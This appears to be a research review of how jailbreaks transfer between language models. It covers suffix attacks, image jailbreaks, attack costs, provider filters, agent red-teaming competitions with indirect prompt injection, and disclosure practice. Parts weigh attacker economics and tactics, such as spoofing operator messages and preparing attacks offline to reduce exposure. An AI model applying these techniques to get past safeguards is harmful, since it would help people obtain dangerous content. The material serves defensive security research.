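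Sensitivity to word order is a poor explanation for why suffixes transfer worse than ordinary-language prompts. Lin et al. support their account by showing that the suffix depends on the order of its words. Swapping its two halves reduced its importance on the source model from 63% to 40%. But rearranging the ordinary-language prompt reduced that prompt's importance almost as much, from 67% to 49%, and prompts of that kind transferred well to the Llama models.

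In Zou and colleagues' searches, transfer improved at first, so some of what a search finds on one model is useful on others. Transfer then declined as the searches continued, which is better evidence for overfitting.

### Shared inputs and private representations

A suffix is text, so an attacker can send the same suffix to any model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that instead add numbers directly to a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

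The two-number example shows why. A second model could behave identically to the first but have every activation rotated by a quarter turn, so that its refusal direction is (−3, 4) instead of (4, 3). Suffix 1 moved the first model's activations by (−5, 0). It would move the second model's by (0, −5), which also lowers the position along the refusal direction by 4. An attacker with access to the first model's activations could instead add (−4, −3) to them directly. This points directly away from refusal and lowers the position by 5. Adding the same two numbers to the second model's activations would move them at right angles to its refusal direction, leaving their position along that direction unchanged.

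Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. In their proof, each model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w converts that representation into an output. If a second model rotates the representations and adjusts w to match, the two models give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input does the same damage to both. Adding the same change δ to both models' representations, however, changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, the effect on the second model is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. With 4,096 numbers in the representation, its average size is about 1% of the effect on the first.

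The proof shows why internal attacks are fragile, but it explains less about text attacks because it assumes that the models respond identically to every input, which guarantees that prompts transfer perfectly. Real models differ in much more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and many text jailbreaks don't transfer.

Their experiments used real models to test the claim about internal attacks. They optimised prefixes made of numbers that correspond to no actual words, and these almost never transferred between independently developed language models. The prefixes did transfer consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model, which they made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at several points. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 within this group, but below 0.05 for independently developed models.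 The negative results are less certain because the attacks varied a lot from run to run, even on the models they were optimised on.

Alignment in this sense is stricter than representational similarity, which Angell and colleagues measured by counting the neighbours that inputs share across the models. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change which inputs are neighbours. Two models could therefore score perfectly on this measure and be vulnerable to the same text, yet each resist internal attacks developed on the other.

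### Image jailbreaks as a test case

Models that accept images provide a good test, because an attacker can alter an image in much finer steps than text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) computed image jailbreaks and tested them on more than 40 open models. An image always worked on the model it was computed on but had little or no effect on others, even those that shared its image-processing component or language model. Images computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model.

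The exceptions involved nearly identical models. When the target had the same starting point as the source but some extra training data, the image raised the target's score for harmful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Further training gradually removed the effect. When the researchers used eight very similar source models, they got strong transfer to most of the closely related targets.

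Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the connector between the image network and the language model. In these models, the image network turns the image into numbers, and the connector converts them into a form the language model can use. Each model learns its own connector, so two similar language models can receive very different numbers for the same image. An image jailbreak then behaves like an internal attack, although the attacker changes only the input.

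Two experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they computed text suffixes on pairs of these models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from zero to 100%, so the models were not generally immune to transfer. In the second, they computed attacks on the connector's output, using only the language model behind it, and these transferred. Changing where the attack entered the model therefore restored transfer, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between transfer and similarity.

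Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the size of the search space may also affect transfer. By their rough count, there are about 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens (words or word fragments), but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that works only on its source models. This would explain why attacking eight models at once took no longer than attacking one.

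*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this second explanation. It reports image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributes earlier failures to searches that overfitted the source model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, describes mismatched internal interfaces as a natural defence against transfer. The newer attack suggests that developers shouldn't rely on this defence. Schaeffer and colleagues had cautioned that their own failures didn't prove transferable images impossible.

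### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of the interventions in these studies change one model at a time. They show that the refusal direction and jailbreak vectors can control refusals within a model, but the evidence linking suffix push to transfer between models is still only a correlation from one pair. A more direct test would take suffixes that transfer, add back the movement along the target's refusal direction that they removed, and see whether the target refuses again. To show that this lost movement explains transfer, researchers would also need to check that the same correction doesn't change answers to harmless requests.

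The refusal direction probably exists in larger models, since Arditi and colleagues found it in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They caution that their findings may not extend to leading proprietary systems. The suffix measurements are harder to extrapolate because Ball and colleagues' features explained least on Llama 3.2, where suffixes seldom worked. Frontier developers have also put far more effort into safety training than went into that one-billion-parameter model.

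Newer training may also make a single boundary between refusing and complying less useful. A model trained to give the most helpful safe answer, as OpenAI's now are, might respond to a suspicious request with partial help instead of a refusal. Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to reconsider a request after the end of the prompt, which is where Ball and colleagues measured activations. A separate filter adds another model with its own representations, and a suffix that suppresses refusal in the main model won't necessarily affect the filter.

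Gupta and colleagues cite research arguing that models' internal representations converge as the models grow, which would make transfer easier, perhaps even for attacks on those representations. On closed models, only the developers can check this, because outsiders can't see the activations. The developers could run suffixes from open models on their own systems and measure whether the ones that work push the activations away from refusal the most.

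## Studies that measure what an attack costs

The worked examples used made-up costs, but two research groups measured real ones in 2026. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the computation that attacks use, and Timm and colleagues added up what commercial providers charge for the queries. The results help show when it is worth developing a prompt on one model to use on another.

### Counting computation

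Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. An attack needs the same number of them on any hardware. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process each token.

Each step of the suffix search computes one gradient and tries 128 altered suffixes, counted as 131 runs of the model. With a 100-token prompt, one step takes about 13 trillion operations (13 TFLOPs) on a model with half a billion parameters and 183 TFLOPs on one with seven billion. The larger model needs about 3.5 TFLOPs to write a 250-token answer, so attacks that just send prompts and read the answers use far less compute.

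The study compared suffix search with two attacks in ordinary language. In one, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. In the other, the attacker applies one of eight stock templates at random. The table shows the average computation per request needed to get harmful answers to half of 200 requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | Suffix search | Rewriting | Templates |
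|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 20.0 TFLOPs (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

Suffix search takes twenty times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest, while templates take less than three times as much. These totals probably leave out the model that judges the answers, since one judgement takes about 32 TFLOPs by the published formula, which is more than several of the totals in the table. An attacker may not need a judge, but including it would narrow the gap between attacks that use little compute and those that use a lot.

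Safety training can make one kind of attack harder and another easier. Rewriting requests succeeded 75% of the time against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. But suffixes worked on 67% of requests to the version with extra training, up from 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that developers trained this version against attacks in natural language, which suffixes don't resemble.

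### Is a transferred suffix cheaper?

In the transfer test, suffixes found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The search on the Qwen2.5 model used 20 TFLOPs per request and succeeded on half the requests, so each working suffix took about 40 TFLOPs to find. Trying a suffix on Qwen3-8B takes about 4 more. The expected compute per success on Qwen3-8B is therefore (40 + 4) ÷ 0.15, or about 290 TFLOPs.

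A direct search on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 used 400 TFLOPs per request and succeeded on half of the requests, or 800 TFLOPs per success. By these figures, transfer saves computation if its success rate exceeds about 5.5%.

The comparison is rough because Ehghaghi and colleagues report no direct suffix search on Qwen3-8B. That model may well be harder to attack than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, since suffixes never succeeded on as many as half the requests even against the smaller Qwen3-4B. If so, transfer saves more than these figures suggest.

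The choice of source model could reverse the result. The methods section names Tulu3-8B-DPO, a much larger model on which finding each working suffix took about 1,040 TFLOPs. At the same 15% rate, each transferred success from that source would take about 7,000 TFLOPs, far more than a direct one. It would still take about 3,600 at 29%, the highest transfer rate the results allow for that source. The small Qwen model is the more likely source because the results section names it and it fits the published efficiency figure of 0.0049 units of risk per TFLOP, which implies that reaching 15% took about 30 TFLOPs.

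An attacker who wants to save computation would do better with templates than with transferred suffixes. Templates use about 46 TFLOPs per success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, less than a sixth of what a transferred suffix uses.

All of these amounts come to very little money. Ten steps of suffix search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. At an illustrative rental price of $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents. The main reason to transfer a suffix is that attackers cannot get a closed model's gradients, and the saving in computation hardly matters.

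### Why a bigger budget didn't help

Success on the target levelled off at 15%, although the budget went up to ten steps. If each try had an independent 15% chance of success, five tries would succeed on 56% of requests. The tries were not independent, because some requests worked early and the others kept failing. The estimate of 290 TFLOPs therefore applies to an attacker who will accept whichever answers the attack produces, since one who needs a particular answer may get it immediately or never.

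Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the ceiling depends on the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target, not on computation. Their search procedure may also have contributed, because it stops once a suffix works. It succeeded on half the requests on the source model with 20 TFLOPs, enough for only about one and a half steps. If the transfer test used the same stopping rule, raising the budget to ten steps would have left most of the suffixes unchanged.

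Repeating the whole search would be a better test of independence. The researchers ran it with ten random seeds but published only the average success rate, 15%. If the runs were independent, at least one would succeed on about 80% of requests. If every run succeeded on the same requests, that figure would be only 15%. An attacker deciding whether to try another suffix needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

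### The same attacks on four commercial models

Timm and colleagues sent 1,500 attacks to four closed models in June and July 2026. They made 1,000 by combining their building blocks at random, and an experienced attacker on the team put together the other 500. None of the attacks adapted to the target's answers.

The researchers first tested every attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half the requests in a domain, they tested it on 24 new ones. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal for a model if it reached the 75% cut-off on the full set for any one domain.

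| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, out of 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The models would have refused nearly all of these requests without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, and each of the other models did so for at most one.

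The threshold is in effect stricter than 75% because the automated judges missed 23.6% of the answers that people counted as successful jailbreaks, and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a count of zero doesn't mean that no attack got a harmful answer.

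The dollar figures depend on how the researchers calculate them. Each average in the table is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By this method, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost for Grok at $24 in the cyber domain. Timm and colleagues' more detailed estimate, which corrects for similar candidates, is $206, making cyber the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains.

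They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate with 95% confidence that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. They also found none for biological requests to Grok and Gemini, and give the same figure. Because the figure is the same for all four models, it can't show which safeguards are strongest. It is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that enough effort can still produce a universal jailbreak for all of these models.

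### How many attacks worked on both weak models

Because every attack ran on every model, the counts also give limits on transfer. Among the 500 expert-built attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Those add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks were universal on both. The table shows the range of possible transfer rates and the rate to expect if success on one model were independent of success on the other.

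| Direction | Lowest possible | If unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok to Gemini | 30% | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini to Grok | 50% | 77% | 100% |

These rates are high for attacks that have to work on most requests in a domain. However, an attack might be universal for cyber requests on Grok and for chemical requests on Gemini, so the rates within a single domain could be lower.

High transfer doesn't make it worthwhile to test expert-built attacks on another model first. An untested expert-built attack already had a 46% chance of being universal on Gemini, and success on Grok could raise that chance by a factor of 1.3 at most. By the break-even rule, that justifies spending no more than 30% of the cost of one Gemini test on testing with Grok first. Among random attacks, anywhere from none to all 18 of those that worked on Gemini may also have worked on Grok. If all 18 did, an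 attack that worked on Grok was 16 times as likely as an untested one to work on Gemini. Testing on another model first could therefore help a novice much more than an expert.

Timm and colleagues show three techniques that consistently raised attack success on both of the weak models and in every domain, and three whose effect varied. These six were selected as examples, so they don't show what share of techniques transfer.

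The results fit Timm and colleagues' view that a jailbreak's mechanism survives rewording, since attacks built mostly from public ideas worked on two current models. They didn't run the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones, so how much the rewriting helped is unknown. Updating a model doesn't necessarily remove a mechanism. Grok 4.5 resisted all ten of the expert-built attacks that had been universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

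### Where transfer would save the most

If finding a universal jailbreak for Grok directly costs $58, developing it on another model can't save more than $58. Doing so could make a bigger difference to the attacker's exposure. The first round tested every candidate on 40 harmful requests, so random search needed about 630 requests to find one universal jailbreak on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini, before confirming that it worked.

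Whether that exposure matters depends on how the provider responds. In the interview, Gleave described account bans as weak because people can buy new accounts from resellers, and suggested requiring a deposit of perhaps $500. If a provider banned each account after 100 harmful requests and kept the deposit, an attacker running the search on Grok would lose six deposits, or $3,000, on top of the $58 in usage fees. Such a policy could therefore make offline development attractive even when the target model is poorly defended.

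Labour is another cost that neither study measures. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their toolkit. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, measures the time experts need to break a model, and reports that it rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. If skilled work costs $100 an hour, seven hours costs $700, which is more than the queries cost in many of these cases.

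Transfer would help attackers most against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where direct search is expensive, but none of the 385 expert-built attacks that were universal on Grok was universal on either. If those attacks were independent, a true transfer rate above 0.8% would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. But many of them share building blocks, so the true rate could be higher than 0.8%.

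Even a transfer rate of 0.8% might be useful to an attacker. If each attack that works on Grok costs $58, the attacker would spend about $7,400, plus the cost of testing, for each success on a stronger model, compared with at least $14,200 using random search. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a worthwhile saving.

Grok and Gemini are not open-weight models, so an attacker who used either as a source model would still expose the work to its provider. Gleave said that FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and broken each one within a few hours. A source model is easy to find, but attacks that work on an easily broken model may be unlikely to work on one that is harder to break.

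Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released since these tests. It uses attacks from public competitions and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons requests was 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates show that fixed attacks still occasionally work on both models, but they can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak.

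### Filters that an attacker can't download

An attacker who develops a prompt on an open-weight model can't test it beforehand against the filters around a commercial product, because the provider runs those filters on its own servers and an outsider sees only whether a message got through. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service blocked plain technical requests before the model wrote anything.

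| Requests blocked | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which Gemini and Grok blocked most requests, and the only one in which neither had a universal jailbreak. This suggests that filters that read the request make a large difference, but they can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's request filters blocked few chemical or explosives requests, yet it had no universal jailbreak in those domains, so refusal training or filters that read the answer must have stopped the attacks there.

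In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks, including suffixes that others had computed in advance, against the company's own filter for biological and chemical weapons. The filter blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the clear exception, getting past the filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests.

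Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for a string of text to put before a request. It doesn't need gradients, but an attacker can't run it offline because it needs repeated responses from the deployed filter. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 strings from one search, and the strings worked across three Claude models because the same filter protects all three. When a company's models share a filter, an attack that gets past it can therefore work on all of them, even if the models differ.

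Some filters depend more on the main model. Gleave said that developers increasingly use probes, small classifiers that take the main model's activations as input, because they add very little computation. A prompt that changes those activations might get past the probe as well as the refusal training. An attacker could then develop a suffix offline that has some effect on a filter they have never seen, although neither Gleave nor Zhu and colleagues report testing this.

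Gleave also said that gradient-based transfer now works "a bit less well", perhaps because companies' training methods have diverged, making it harder to find a good stand-in for a closed model. In Gleave's experience, the strongest approach is to use persuasion to develop most of the attack and then run automated search on the target to make it reliable. An attacker could prepare the persuasive part offline and run only the final search where the provider can see it, which would reduce the attacker's exposure.

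### What a jailbroken answer is worth

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by the capability they give an attacker, which includes how accurate the answers are.

It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answers:

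jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solves 94% of the school problems. When a second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past the refusals, accuracy fell to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Accuracy barely fell when the prompt was filled with examples of compliance or when the model was fine-tuned to stop refusing. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy.

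For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's own safety training to make it refuse. They reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, and compared the model's answers with its answers to similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance less in newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on harmless science questions, mostly in biology. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

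Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Ciphers make up 19 of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, and more capable models are better at decoding them. The largest losses in Nikolić and colleagues' study came from automated rewriting, and if the rewriting removes or distorts part of the question, a more capable model can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, which should lower the measured tax.

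Even a small tax can make an attack unprofitable when the target's answer is worth only a little more than an open model's. In the earlier example, the target's answer was worth $100 and the open model's $80, and trying the prompt on 20 targets earned $20 after costs. If value falls in proportion to accuracy, a 7.7% tax reduces the value of the target's answer to about $92 and turns the $20 profit into a $3 loss. The open model's answer keeps nearly all its value because an attacker can remove that model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

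The prompts most likely to transfer may avoid most of this loss in accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, precomputed suffixes had almost no effect on accuracy, and role-play prompts reduced it by less than 10% on every model above Haiku 4.5. Complex ciphers reduced accuracy the most, but Angell and colleagues had found that ciphers transfer poorly.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on tasks that require many steps. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied some of the jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training while it worked as an agent, and its performance fell by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants a company's assistant to search records or make payments would need it to work as an agent, so the loss of performance could be greatest where access to the target is most valuable.

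## Evidence from competitions and deployed systems

Agents that can search records or make payments are valuable targets. In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack agents built on 22 leading models. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in a month, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded.

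The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a policy the agent had to follow. For example, a medical clerk must not reveal another patient's records, and a pharmaceutical sales agent must not sell insulin above the legal price. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break the policy, so the results cover a wider range of misbehaviour than the jailbreak studies.

Participants could attack through the chat or by indirect prompt injection, such as planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Transfer matters especially for indirect attacks, because someone who plants text on a web page often can't choose which company's agent will read it. Reaching a second agent requires nothing more from the attacker, so c in the payoff formula is close to zero. Since n may also be very large, even a low transfer rate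 could be profitable.

### Which attacks transferred

The organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best. The easiest targets were OpenAI's smaller o3-mini and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that worked on a robust model generally worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

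This is better evidence that tough models make good sources than Ball and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.2 with Qwen, because the competition tried attacks from many sources on the same targets. The result for o3 is less convincing than the one for Claude. The organisers added o3 late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and they warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. Many of the attacks recorded against o3 may have first been used on other models, and an attack that has transferred once is more likely to transfer again.

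This pattern is bad for an attacker who works offline, because the two best source models for transferred attacks are closed, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 was one of the easiest to break.

The competition's benchmark allows a rough estimate of the overall transfer rate. For each model and scenario, the organisers kept up to five attacks that had passed a stricter judge. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks, about 107 per scenario, on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios.

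For each model tested, at most five of the 107 attacks had been collected from successful attacks on that same model. If each try used a random attack, the others must have succeeded at least 16% of the time on the toughest model and 58% on the weakest, even if those five always worked. These figures are close to transfer rates, since every attack had already worked on some model. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so any attack that worked on them had transferred.

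With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Ten independent attacks that each work 20% of the time would succeed at least once in 89% of scenarios, so these attacks can't all have been failing in the same scenarios. By contrast, the success rate of the suffixes in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment levelled off at 15% of requests, however long the search ran. An attacker with a varied collection of prompts therefore has a much better chance than one who keeps refining similar prompts.

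Most attacks suited only one scenario and one model, but some worked as templates into which an attacker could insert almost any request. The paper gives the example of a single message that caused policy violations in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% each on Llama 3.3 and Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. The organisers picked out this attack for its wide reach, but it still worked noticeably better on the Gemini models than on the other two.

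Three strategies were especially common among participants: imitating new instructions from the system's operator, the model's own reasoning, or a notice that a new session had begun. Variants of the first strategy broke every model in every scenario. This shows that a strategy can work across many models and scenarios when people keep adapting it, but any fixed version had a lower success rate.

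In competition data that Davies presented, models' scores on a science benchmark, a measure of general ability, explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness to attack. Davies attributes most of the recent improvement in robustness to developers' investment in particular safeguards.

### How prizes and volunteers affect the results

The 2025 competition paid people for the total number of breaks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The payments for volume and speed rewarded anyone who found one reusable template and ran it against every target. The resulting collection of attacks therefore probably contains more transferable ones than a collection written by people who each cared about a single target.

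The prizes averaged $2.77 per successful attack and about ten cents per attempt. Participants also attacked simulated systems with the organisers' permission, so they didn't have to weigh the risk of being caught. Their persistence is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a criminal would make.

A small minority of volunteers produces most of the data. Gray Swan reports that one group of 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If a few dozen prolific people favour the same template, its success will look like evidence of a weakness common to many models, though it may partly reflect what those people like to try.

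The volunteers have also changed. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Public results could therefore understate what the most skilled attackers can do.

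Two later competitions focused on indirect prompt injection. In the first, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarised in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model. The second began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

### Old attacks on new models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from 19 competitions held since September 2024, and Gray Swan's researchers test new models on private benchmarks. The table extends the November 2026 success rates per attempt to a third model and to biological weapons.

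| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These figures would be transfer rates over time if people had discovered every attack by testing earlier models. They probably discovered many that way, but Gray Swan doesn't say which model each attack first broke. The 2025 competition included several unreleased models, so participants may have found some attacks on an early version of the model under test. The figures suggest that old attacks occasionally work on new models, but they can't give a precise rate.

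Low rates can still be useful to someone who already has a large collection of prompts. For an even chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 50 independent attempts at a 1.4% success rate, or 11 at 6.2%. A real attacker would probably need more, because similar prompts tend to fail together.

These rates are far below the 16% to 58% estimated from the 2025 benchmark. Better safeguards may explain the gap, but so may the type of request. The 2025 benchmark mostly tested whether agents followed company policies, whereas developers put special effort into blocking weapons requests. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An attacker's chances of success may therefore depend as much on the request as on the age of the prompt.

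Success rates in live competitions also count participants' failed experiments. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the 2025 results, participants succeeded on 3.4% of live attempts, while a single attack replayed from the finished collection broke policy in at least 20% of scenarios. Choosing prompts that had already worked somewhere raised the success rate about sixfold or more, though the stricter judge's selection also contributed. By the break-even rule, a sixfold rise would justify spending up to five times the cost of an attempt on finding such a prompt.

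### Case reports

The strongest recent case is a transfer between two generations of the same company's model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. FAR.AI ran the test itself, on a named model that others can download. But the two models are closely related, and the new one was very poorly defended, since low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The case shows that a known weakness can persist through a major release, but it provides little evidence of whether jailbreaks transfer to a different company's product.

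Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute broke one model in ten minutes by starting with a public attack it already knew, but took seven hours to break a later model. If the same attack had still worked, the team would have broken the later model in minutes too, so much of the extra time may have gone into finding a replacement. The evidence is of moderate strength because the account is first-hand, but Davies names neither the models nor the attack, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

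A September 2026 interview is closer to the offline route but is weaker evidence. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Fredrikson described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper, in which jailbreaks found on Vicuna transferred to the GPT models. CyberScoop's summary gives no model names, dates or success rates, so the remark may refer to that 2023 work and shouldn't count as an independent finding.

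The weakest evidence is the July 2026 announcement by a jailbreaker known as Pliny of a technique said to work on all models. Pliny didn't publish the technique, which keeps it from other attackers but also prevents outsiders from testing how many models it works on, or for how many requests.

### How long a prompt keeps working

The payoff formula counts one try per target, but an attacker can profit from a prompt repeatedly until the provider blocks it. In 2023, prompts circulated openly for months. *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues, examined 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the most effective had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, so this is only indirect evidence of how long it remained effective.

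More recent evidence is mixed. The DeepSeek jailbreak kept working beyond the model it was written for, but the biological attacks that had been universal on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They disagree with Google's argument that such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

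Both positions could be right about different fixes. Developers can quickly train a filter to recognise one family of prompts, but removing the underlying weakness from a model may take much longer.

### Whether a fix at one company reaches the others

The value of sharing a jailbreak report depends on how soon the other companies would have found the problem themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that a prompt works on five companies' models. The first company blocks it after 10 days, and the other four find and block it on their own after 100, so the prompt is usable for 410 model-days. If the first company's report led the others to block it on day 20, the total would be 90. Sharing the report would cut the prompt's usable time by more than three-quarters without making any single model harder to jailbreak.

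In practice, several obstacles hinder sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, and received only an automated reply.

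A company that accepts reports may still restrict what the finder can do next. OpenAI and Anthropic run their weapons-related reporting programmes under non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The agreements therefore hinder researchers most when a jailbreak transfers, since someone whose prompt works on only one model has no other company to warn.

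One exception is Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. However, it doesn't pay them and covers only cyber misuse. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this channel, which would help show how often a fix at one company leads to a fix at another.

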